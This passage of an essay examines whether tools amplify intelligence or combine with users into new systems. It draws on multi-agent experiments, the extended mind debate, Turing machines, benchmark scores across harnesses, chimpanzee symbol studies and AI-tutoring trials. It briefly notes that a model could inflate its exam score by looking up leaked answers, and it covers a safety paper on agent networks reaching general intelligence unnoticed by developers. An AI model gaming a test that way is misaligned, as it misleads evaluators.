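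The researchers divided the task into steps themselves, making each move one step, and they put a strategy for the whole puzzle into every request. Given that strategy, each move follows almost mechanically, and a short ordinary program could also solve the puzzle. Language models most often suggested the same strategy when nobody gave them one. The researchers chose this design to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. The experiment shows that a modest model can be made extremely reliable, but people had done much of the problem-solving beforehand. In a preliminary test on multiplying large numbers, other copies of the model proposed and voted on how to divide the task, with promising results.

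### When more calls or more agents hurt

Asking the same model more often can make its majority answer worse. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) traces this to differences in difficulty between questions. As an invented example, suppose 60% of a test's questions are easy and the rest are hard. A model has an 85% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 40% chance on each hard one, where it otherwise gives the same tempting wrong answer. A single call per question scores 67% on average. With many independent calls, the majority is almost always right on the easy questions and wrong on the hard ones, so the score falls towards 60%.

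| Calls per question | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 94% | 35% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 99% | 29% | 70.9% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 60.8% |

The first few votes fix many mistakes on easy questions. After that, few of those mistakes remain, but further voting keeps making the model more consistently wrong on hard questions. The jury theorem applies to each question separately, so the model's average accuracy of 67% doesn't guarantee that more voting will help.

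An agent is a language model in a harness that lets it take a series of actions, such as searching, running code and reading the results. Agents can talk to each other and divide up work, but they also spend time coordinating. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same total amount of computing, so each team member had less than an agent working alone. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score.

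| Task | Single agent's success | Change with the worst kind of team | Change with the best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

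The average change over all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%. Financial analysis divided well because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the supplies, though both were quick to look up. The team used up its budget on messages.

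Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. In office work, a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and the best kind of team still did slightly better. The researchers' formula explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on cases held back for testing, although it picked the best arrangement 87% of the time. The worst kind of team in most of these tasks was also a poor version of a jury, since its members worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

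The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones may coordinate better or have less need to. The experiment also fixed the total amount of computing, so it compares giving that amount to one agent with splitting it among several. A team may do better if every agent gets the full amount. More agents can still disappoint, and *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists the usual explanations: they repeat each other's work, lack variety and take more effort to coordinate.

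### General ability from narrower systems

Some researchers think general machine intelligence will come from many limited systems working together. In a 2019 report, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. He argued that superhuman abilities are more likely to come from coordinating these services than from a single all-purpose agent.

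In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop a similar idea that they call patchwork AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do any task people routinely do. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The first agent receives the request. It asks the second to find news and company filings, the third to extract the figures and the fourth to write code that analyses trends, and then it combines the results.

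For such a network to become generally intelligent, its agents would need complementary skills, a common way to communicate, and a way to find the right agent for each job. Connecting them would also have to be cheap. Tomašev and colleagues think economics favours this outcome, because a business won't pay for the most powerful model when a cheaper specialist is good enough. They worry that general intelligence could arise this way without anyone noticing, since developers test individual systems. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across many fields.

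The results on financial analysis give their example some support, since teams did much better than single agents at this kind of work. But in those experiments, a single agent with all the tools could do about a third of the tasks. The agents in the imagined network can't write the report alone partly because each has only some of the tools, so a single agent with all of them might do just as well as the network.

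A more basic objection is that someone or something has to divide up the work. The agent that receives the request has to know what a financial report needs, who can provide it and whether the pieces fit together, which may take most of the intelligence involved. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, people did this part. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a better coordinating agent could suddenly make a network much more capable. They also think a network might work without one if agents could find and buy each other's skills, as companies do in a market. Markets achieve things that no participant could plan, but their participants are people, who are already intelligent.

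People could also supply the missing intelligence in a network of machines. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the machines set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs. If people coordinated the work, we would learn little from the network about what machines can do.

The parts have also turned out less narrow than Drexler's proposal might suggest. Many of today's specialised agents are the same general language model with different instructions and tools. A network of such agents may well be more capable than any one of them, but it would not show that general intelligence can come from parts that lack it.

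### Ten thousand strong agents

The most impressive achievement by a group of agents so far is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages.

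These agents weren't weak parts, because each ran on an internal model that OpenAI describes as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". GPT‑6 Astra was itself strong enough to turn the finished proof into a form that a computer could check. The agents could also run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

People contributed too. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try various approaches. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the researchers moved agents from other problems and showed them that solution. They later used another AI system to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the work also relied heavily on a strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and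 Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their version needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the agents found a way around this.

Large numbers are especially useful in mathematics because a proof can be checked. The agents didn't have to outvote anyone, since one correct proof was enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

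1 − (1 − *q*)*ᴺ*

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 almost always will. With a test that recognized correct answers, the 15 models that answered questions about Colombian law would have scored 98.4%. Attempts don't have to be right more often than chance when there is a good test, but *q* still has to be large enough for the number of attempts one can make, as Ashby found with strings of random symbols.

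The agents also read one another's messages and built on partial results, so the formula describes their work only roughly. OpenAI's account includes no attempt by a single agent or by a group of weaker ones, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the strength of each.

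## Does the ability belong to the user, the tool or the two together?

An ability that depends on a tool usually belongs to the user and the tool together, because neither has it alone. Whether the tool has improved the user or become part of something new depends on what one counts as part of the system.

Suppose Nora multiplies two six-digit numbers correctly 10% of the time in her head and 90% of the time when she writes the intermediate steps in a notebook. One could say that the notebook amplifies her ability from 10% to 90%. One could also say that Nora and the notebook form a new system that is right 90% of the time, though Nora alone is right only 10% of the time and the notebook can't multiply at all. Both descriptions fit the same scores and differ only in whether the notebook counts as a tool or a part.

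People who say that tools only amplify intelligence tend to credit a person with what the person can do with a search engine, but judge a machine by what it can do without one. If only the user's own ability counts, a search engine that supplies an answer makes neither the person nor the machine more intelligent. If what the user and the tool can do together counts, either combination may be more capable than the user was alone.

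### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argued that the line around a mind doesn't have to follow the skin. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the museum's address, 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. The argument then runs as follows:

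1. A stored memory counts as a belief because of what it does. It is available when its owner needs it, and it guides what the owner does.
2. Otto's notebook does the same for Otto.
3. Whether information is inside or outside the skin makes no difference in itself.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and part of his mind is outside his head.

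Clark and Chalmers support the premise about the skin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to turn a shape by 90 degrees in their heads, but about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. They often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape, we would call that part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers conclude that there is "nothing sacred about skull and skin", because they see no good reason to treat the button differently from the implant.

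Most objections concern whether the notebook does what a memory does. A thief could steal the notebook and Otto can't read it in the shower, but Inga's memory is also vulnerable and sometimes unavailable, since a surgeon could tamper with her brain and she can't use her memory while she is asleep. Reading is slower than remembering, but someone whose memory worked slowly would still have beliefs. Otto also has to look at the page to recall something. Clark and Chalmers reply that the robot in the film *The Terminator* sees recalled information displayed in front of him, and that this is still his memory.

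Clark and Chalmers count only some of the things a person uses as part of the person's mind. In their example, Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it, can get at it easily, and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they were unsure whether this matters. They thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions for most people. So even on their theory, a search engine is usually a tool and not part of its user's mind.

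### Connected to a mind or part of it?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of fallaciously inferring that something is part of a mind from its close connection to one. They illustrate this inference with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. The nerves that make a muscle contract are closely connected to the muscle, but they aren't part of it.

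Adams and Aizawa argue that whether something thinks depends on what goes on inside it. They propose that thinking must involve states whose meaning doesn't depend on social convention. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from convention, as a stop sign does, but people can't decide by agreement what the firing of a particular group of nerve cells will mean. Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains process information by different principles from notebooks and DVD players, and that human memory follows its own psychological laws. They base this conclusion on evidence, accept that new evidence could overturn it, and admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

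Adams and Aizawa are right that connection isn't enough, but the argument from Otto also depends on the notebook doing the same job as a memory. They say that by Clark's reasoning, a rock would be part of someone's memory if the person always carried, used and trusted it. But a blank rock doesn't do the job of a memory, because it holds no information to look up. The disagreement is about whether doing the same job is enough, or whether the job has to be done the way a brain does it.

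In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), the philosopher Robert Rupert offered a less radical description, in which the mind stays inside the person but relies heavily on its surroundings. Suppose your best friend is the only other living thing in the room. To turn and speak to them, you don't need a detailed mental picture of the room, because you can just look for whatever is moving. The room saves you a lot of mental work, but that doesn't make it part of your mind. Similarly, nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy wasn't part of the invasion.

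Rupert argues that if both descriptions explain people's behaviour equally well, we should keep the one that requires less change to existing theories. Clark and Chalmers also appeal to simplicity. One could explain Otto's walk by his belief that the address was in his notebook and the fact that the notebook contained "53rd Street". They think this adds an unnecessary step, as would explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

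Otto reaches the museum on either view, so no test of what he can do will settle the question. The choice of view does affect other matters, such as whether taking his notebook is more like theft or more like injury. But even the ethics of such cases may not depend entirely on which view we choose. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that disrupting an AI system someone reasons with needs a justification even if the system is only an aid.

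### Chatbots and trust

In 2025 Clark extended the theory to generative AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued that such systems can in principle be part of a person's mind, and that people therefore need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that keep outsourced thinking from degrading their own. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, Clark said if outside information is properly integrated with what the brain knows, "it counts as part of your extended mind". He expected people to get used to this as they adopt more personalised AI.

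Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, but sensible people check what a chatbot tells them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that a language model used well therefore fails the original test, which requires automatic trust. The user who best meets that condition accepts every reply. In the Argentine experiment, most of the people with an assistant submitted its text as their whole answer. By this standard they came closest to making it part of their minds, yet they contributed the least. A close connection between user and tool is therefore a poor sign that the user is applying their own intelligence.

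Clark also puts the living organism at the centre of any extended mind. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this and suggests that a machine could be at the centre, with people extending what it can do. If a notebook can be part of a person's mind because of the job it does, it seems we must say the same of a machine's search engine.

### A machine with a tape

Computing has an exact example of an ability that belongs to two parts together. A finite control is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads one symbol at a time, and the symbol and its current state determine the next state. Its task is to decide whether a string of brackets is balanced, meaning that all the brackets pair up, each opening one with a later closing one. For example, (()) is balanced and (() is not.

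No finite control can check whether brackets are balanced if they can be nested to any depth. Suppose a control has three states, and we give it strings of zero, one, two and three opening brackets. With four strings and only three states, at least two strings must leave it in the same state, say the strings of one and three. Any further input then produces the same result for both. If we add one closing bracket to each, the control must therefore give the same answer for `()` and `((()`, even though only the first is balanced. The same argument works for a control with a million states, using a million and one strings.

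With an unlimited tape that it can write on, the control can make a mark for each opening bracket and erase one for each closing bracket. The string is balanced if there is always a mark to erase and none remains at the end. A handful of states is enough for any depth of nesting. The ability to write is essential, because mathematicians proved in 1959 that a finite control that can only reread its input, however often, can recognise no more than one that reads it once.

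The tape can't check brackets either, because it only holds marks. A finite control with a tape is a Turing machine. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single such machine can carry out any computation that any other can, given suitable instructions on its tape. Its control can be tiny. In 1962 Minsky described one with seven states and four symbols, so at most 28 rules cover everything it does.

Real machines have limited memory, so the difference between control and tape is less sharp in practice. A control needs at least 1,000,001 states to keep track of brackets nested up to a million deep. Twenty bits of memory provide that many, and the result is the same whether we call those bits part of the control or a short tape.

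Minsky's machine is universal, which means it can run any program, but it isn't intelligent. It does nothing useful with a blank tape, because someone or something still has to find a program that solves the problem. Picking the right program out of all those 1,000 bits long requires up to 1,000 bits of selection in Ashby's sense, and the machine does none of it. A clerk who follows instructions exactly is also universal, given unlimited paper and time, so we can't use universality to distinguish the clerk from a great mathematician. But universality means that a very simple part can contribute to any computation if the rest of the system supplies the program.

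### Language models that run code

Earlier research had found that reinforcement learning can make a language model's existing lines of reasoning more or less likely, but can't produce one that the model had no chance of writing. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) proved that giving a model the ability to run computer programs can get around this limit.

Their first proof uses a function whose outputs are random but fixed, so the only way to learn an output is to query the function. If the output has *m* bits, a model without the tool can only guess, and is right with probability 1/2*ᵐ*. For 256 bits, that is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A model with the tool sends one request and copies the reply.

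The second proof relies on the limit on how many tokens a model can process. To check ten million numbers one by one in ordinary language, a model would have to write at least ten million steps, but a program with a loop takes a few dozen tokens however many numbers there are. So for any token limit, some problem is too long for the model to work through in words, but the model can still solve it by writing a short program.

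The proofs have limited bearing on intelligence. The first requires only that the tool hold something the model can't guess, so it would apply just as well to a telephone directory. The second assumes that the model can write the right program. But Lin and Xu also tested models on competition mathematics. When allowed several attempts, a model with the programming language Python did much better than its text-only counterpart, even on problems that depended more on insight than on calculation.

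They describe their result as making language models more capable, but in the mathematics they define the tool-using model as a pair of a language model and a tool. Both descriptions are correct, as they were for Nora and the notebook.

### Swapping one part at a time

You can test how much an ability depends on a part by replacing that part, keeping everything else the same and measuring what changes. The control and the tape together can handle any string of brackets. Removing the tape destroys this ability, and so does replacing the control with one that never writes. By this test each part is responsible for 100% of the ability, and because the shares add up to 200%, they can't be used to divide the credit. A swap shows what a part adds when the other parts are in place, and the result can change if those parts change.

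The simplest swap is to take a model's tools away. The table shows models' scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. R&D World (2026) collected the scores in June, and the companies have since released stronger models. The last column is the gain from tools as a share of the questions each model missed without them.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of missed questions |
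|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

Changing the model mattered more than adding tools. Without tools, the best and worst models were 17.6 points apart, while tools added at most 10.8 points. The weakest model gained the most points, so the tools didn't multiply what the models could do alone. With tools, each model gained a fairly similar share of the points it had missed without them, as users with similar tool-use skill do in the worked model. But these are only four models, and OpenAI and Anthropic each tested their own, so the tools may have differed.

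"With tools" covers several changes at once. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, run code and condense its earlier work to make room for more. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and marked an answer wrong if another model's review confirmed that Mythos Preview had found it in a leaked source. Without such precautions, a model could raise its score by looking up the answers.

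On a test of finding obscure information online, the same model depended far more on its tools. Further notes, *Section 6*, give its score on BrowseComp as 86.9% with tools and 24.0% with neither tools nor reasoning before answering. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because reasoning was removed too, but reasoning alone is unlikely to reveal a fact that is only on a web page. How much of an ability lies in the tool therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

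### One model in several harnesses

No language model can take a series of actions without some kind of harness, so there is no score for the model alone. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based computer games without instructions, shows how much the harness can matter. Players have to work out the rules and even the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how one model did in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons.

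| Effort setting | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With only its notes, the model is like Otto, who relies on what he wrote in his notebook. When its reasoning is preserved, it is more like Inga, who relies on her memory. Preserving the reasoning added 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort, so notes were a poor substitute for memory here. At maximum effort, it also cut the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000.

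OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the 99.9% to the model. That is defensible, because the better harness contained no knowledge of the games and only let the model keep its own reasoning. One could say that this harness gave the model a tool, or that the standard one took away part of its memory. Someone would have to test a weaker model in the same harness to learn how much of the 99.9% depends on GPT-6 Astra.

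In programming, researchers have tried many combinations of models and harnesses. SWE-bench tests whether a system can fix real software faults. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores from different sources, including some for models that are now old.

| Model | Score in the worst harness | Score in the best harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 points |
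| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 points |

Comparing the scores in the worst-score column nearly isolates the effect of the model, because the harness was SWE-agent each time, though Opus had a version with extra tools. Moving from GPT-4o to Opus added 50 points, more than any change of harness did. Opus 4.5 also scored 76.8% in a harness of about 100 lines of code, almost as high as in a much more elaborate one, so stronger models seem to depend less on the harness.

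That conclusion may be partly an effect of the test, since a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the harness still made a large difference to Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own, Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

For models closer in ability, the harness can matter as much as the model. In *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), an analysis of public SWE-bench results, scores typically spanned 15.6 points when the same model ran in different harnesses and 12.0 points when different models ran in the same harness. The paper also estimates separate effects for ten harnesses and seven models. These match the scores almost perfectly, but a close match was nearly guaranteed because the calculation uses 16 adjustable numbers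 to fit only 20 scores.

A swap is informative only if it changes the score by more than repeating the same test does. Repeat entries of the same model and harness typically differed by 5.4 points. One combination scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8% on three occasions, perhaps because its developers kept changing the harness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by as much as 26.7 points in a small experiment, but scores could differ by about 13 points by chance.

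A harness sometimes affects how many tokens a model uses to solve a task more than whether the model solves it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) reached this conclusion after testing three recent models in three harnesses each on 642 tasks. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in a harness that offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds, and half as many in one that added tools for searching and editing files. GLM-5.3, however, used about 3.6 million in every harness.

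The harness can even change which model ranks highest. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings of the same models agreed across harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. It was only 0.15 on a test of using websites, though the true value there could be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58. Harnesses also affected which tasks a model solved, even when its total score barely changed.

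### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Swap tests measure skill, which is how well a system does at a given task. In 2019 François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise it as much as they like by giving a system more built-in knowledge or practice. Block's table of conversations is the extreme case of built-in knowledge. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If two people score 90% on a test of Latvian grammar, one after three years of lessons and the other after a week with a textbook, they are equally skilled, but the second learned far more efficiently.

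By this standard, skill that comes from a tool is weak evidence of intelligence unless we also account for what the tool already contained. A calculator makes its user skilled at arithmetic because engineers built the arithmetic in. A search engine is more complicated because it can also help its user learn something new, such as the rules of an unfamiliar game. If we treat the user and the search engine as one system, the search engine's documents count as knowledge the system started with, and the system deserves less credit for finding an answer in them. If we assess the user alone, the documents count as help the user received. Either way, the knowledge in them isn't evidence that anyone or anything learned efficiently.

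ARC-AGI-3 is designed to measure that efficiency by counting actions. The games require only basic knowledge, such as how objects behave, and each action gives the player more experience. At maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it learns new skills efficiently, at least within these games. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so ARC Prize doesn't claim that the model can learn everything a person can.

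GPT-6 Astra also played in a third harness, where it could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find paths, then a second to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools combined, since the people who played couldn't run code.

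By the end of the maze game, much of the skill was in the four programs. The programs alone could probably still plan routes through similar mazes, but they would be useless in a game with different rules. If someone deleted them, the model could write them again or write others for the new game. So a system can have most of its skill in its tools and still be intelligent in Chollet's sense, if it made the tools itself and needed little experience to do so.

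## Can using a tool make the user itself more intelligent?

A tool makes its user more intelligent if the user gains an ability that remains without the tool. Symbols seem to have had this effect on some chimpanzees and on young children. People who study with AI assistants sometimes learn more than people who work without them, and sometimes less. A neural network that began by playing Go at random became strong by learning to predict the results of a search program. The claim that tools only amplify intelligence doesn't account for such cases, because it depends on the assumption that a tool leaves its user unchanged.

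### Scissors and words

The British psychologist Richard Gregory thought that tools contain intelligence their makers put into them. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) explains that Gregory distinguished "potential intelligence" (stored information) from "kinetic intelligence" (making smart moves). Someone who gets a pair of scissors can cut more safely and quickly without having to invent two blades on a pivot. Like Ashby's telephone directory, the scissors store work that other people have already done.

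Dennett concludes that tool use is a sign of intelligence in two ways. It takes intelligence to recognise a tool and look after it, and the tool then gives intelligence to whoever has it. But people who lose their scissors cut no better than they did before they had them, so scissors alone don't show that a tool can change its user.

Words are a more promising candidate, because people who learn them keep them in their heads. Dennett sorts creatures by how they try out possible actions. Some have a fixed design, which is tested by natural selection. Others try various actions and repeat the ones that bring a reward. Cleverer ones test actions in an internal model of the world, which is safer. "Gregorian creatures" add to that model tools they got from others, most importantly words, so a person can benefit from the thinking of millions of strangers.

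Dennett also discusses Brother John, a French Canadian monk whose epileptic seizures took away all his language for minutes or hours. During a seizure he could still work a tape recorder, without even saying the words to himself. The psychologist Merlin Donald took this as evidence that sophisticated thought doesn't need language. Dennett replied that Brother John had learned such skills with the help of language, and compared thinking without it to barefoot waterskiing, which people can do only briefly and after preparation. If Dennett is right, Brother John kept abilities he had gained through language even when he temporarily lost it. But nobody knows what he could have done if he had never learned to speak. Finding out requires comparing individuals who have symbols with others who don't.

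### Chimpanzees with tokens

Suppose a chimpanzee sees two identical padlocks and then has to choose between two pairs, one of identical cups and the other of a pencil and an eraser. The cups are the right choice because they are the same as each other, as the padlocks are. The chimpanzee has to compare one relation with another, because neither pair contains a padlock that it could match by sight.

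Young chimpanzees with no experience of symbols failed at this task, whatever training they received. They matched single objects easily, and after practising with only a lock and a cup, they matched new objects correctly on the first try.

*Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations* (Thompson, Oden and Boysen, 1997) reports a test of three chimpanzees that had used symbols but had no language training. They had learned to choose a heart shape after seeing two identical objects and a diagonal line after seeing two different ones. The researchers then removed the symbols and gave them the matching task. Every choice on the pairs earned a reward, right or wrong, so the chimpanzees couldn't learn the answers during the test. They chose correctly 80.1% to 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sarah, a chimpanzee that had learned to use plastic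 tokens as words, did about as well.

The symbols may have worked by turning a hard comparison into an easy one. Two padlocks or two cups remind the chimpanzee of the heart, while a pencil and an eraser remind it of the diagonal line. It then only has to match a heart with a heart, which is no harder than matching a cup with a cup. Thompson and colleagues concluded that earlier differences between chimpanzees with and without language training came from experience with such tokens, not from language itself.

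But the young chimpanzees that failed the task had noticed the relations. After handling one pair of objects, they spent longer on a second pair if its relation, same or different, wasn't that of the first. So the symbols probably let chimpanzees use a sameness they could already perceive. Macaque monkeys, which show no sign of noticing whether two pairs have the same relation, got no such benefit. They learned to choose a circle for identical pictures and a triangle for different ones, and applied this to new pictures, but without the circle and triangle they matched pairs no better than chance. This fits the idea that a tool helps only if its user already has some ability for it to work on.

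The evidence is limited, though. Flemming (2010) points out in *An Analogical Paradox for Nonhuman Primates* that the evidence for apes reasoning by analogy comes from fewer than ten animals, most of them specially trained. A fifth chimpanzee, which had not used tokens, failed the matching task, but it also had no experience with number problems, so the lack of tokens may not be why it failed. Nobody had tested whether the successful chimpanzees could do the reverse and choose a pair of identical objects when shown the heart, so it is unclear whether the heart meant "same" to them or was only a learned response.

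Not every animal needed tokens. Six baboons later learned to match pairs of coloured patches without them, and could do so with new colours, but their performance fell to chance when the researchers left a gap between the two patches. Flemming also describes a task in which four capuchin monkeys searched for food under cups of different sizes, and one succeeded by matching relative size. Some monkeys may therefore have failed the usual task because they saw separate objects rather than pairs.

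Children provide better evidence, because the psychologists Mary Jo Rattermann and Dedre Gentner compared those who had learned labels with those who had not. An adult and a child each had three objects arranged by size. The adult put a sticker under one of hers, and the child had to look under the object in the same position, ignoring another that was the same size as the adult's. Without labels, three-year-olds chose correctly 54% of the time with plain objects and 32% with detailed ones. Those who learned to call the objects "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby" got 84%. They still got 57% with new objects and no labels. Four to eight weeks later they got 62%, compared with 28% for children who had never learned the labels.

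Psychologists disagree about how much of human intelligence comes from such tools. *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that human and animal minds differ profoundly in their ability to reason about relations. *Taking symbols for granted?* (Lupyan, 2008) accepts that difference but asks whether external symbol systems produce it. *Relational language supports relational cognition in humans and apes* (Gentner and Christie, 2008) suggests that some ability to reason about relations helps a child learn words for them, and that learning these words then improves the child's reasoning about relations. A small initial difference between species could therefore grow into a large one.

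### What students keep from an AI assistant

In the Argentine experiment, an AI assistant improved the answers people submitted much more than it improved what they could explain afterwards. Other experiments, which were designed to test learning, had conflicting results.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils practising mathematics at a Turkish high school. Some had access to an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some to a version that gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of solutions, and the rest to no chatbot. Compared with having no chatbot, the ordinary one raised practice scores by 48% and the version with hints raised them by 127%. In a later exam without any chatbot, pupils who had used the ordinary one scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. The hints largely prevented this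 loss, but pupils who had received them did not clearly do better in the exam than those who had never had a chatbot.

Adults learning at work had a similar problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. Engineers who handed the coding to the assistant tended to score badly, while those who asked it for explanations did better.

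*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a benefit from access to AI. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. About half of them could use AI. Everyone then took a test without notes or AI, and came back about a week later for another test and essay without help.

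Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the immediate test, where the others averaged 56.3%, and 5.1 points higher a week later. Their later essays were also clearer and more relevant. The immediate test had only five questions, so the gain was about a third of a question per student. But only 68% of the students with access used AI. If access made no difference to the rest, those who used it gained about 10 points. Some students broke the rules during the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

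These results may differ because the assistant replaced different kinds of work. The Turkish pupils could have the chatbot solve the kind of problem that would be in the exam, and the engineers could have theirs write the code they were supposed to be learning to write. The undergraduates had to know about gene editing, and they most often asked the AI to explain it. They spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information, which helped them more in the test than writing did. But the experiments also differed in subject, length and the age of the learners, so this is only a likely explanation.

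How individual students used AI mattered too. About half of the AI users in Contractor and Reyes's experiment worked with it, mainly as a tutor, and about a third had it do the work. The tutored students still had their gains in test scores a week later. The students who had AI draft their essays submitted better essays at first, but this advantage disappeared when they had to write alone.

In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied 318 university students learning either game theory or Python programming. Two-thirds of them, chosen at random, could use a GPT assistant while studying and doing an assignment, but not in the exam. Of the 212 students with the assistant, 38 didn't use it for the assignment and 75 mostly copied its answers. Neither group did much better in the exam than students without AI.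 Assistant users who tried the problems before asking for help, checked its replies or corrected its mistakes did better.

The students chose these habits themselves, so those who did better may have done so partly because they were more capable or motivated. Students from higher-ranked universities and those with more background knowledge were more likely to engage actively. In game theory, behaviour accounted for only 14% to 19% of the link between students' backgrounds and their exam scores. In Python it accounted for just over 30%, in a group of only 54 students. Most of the link therefore had other causes, although the paper's title attributes these students' advantage to behaviour.

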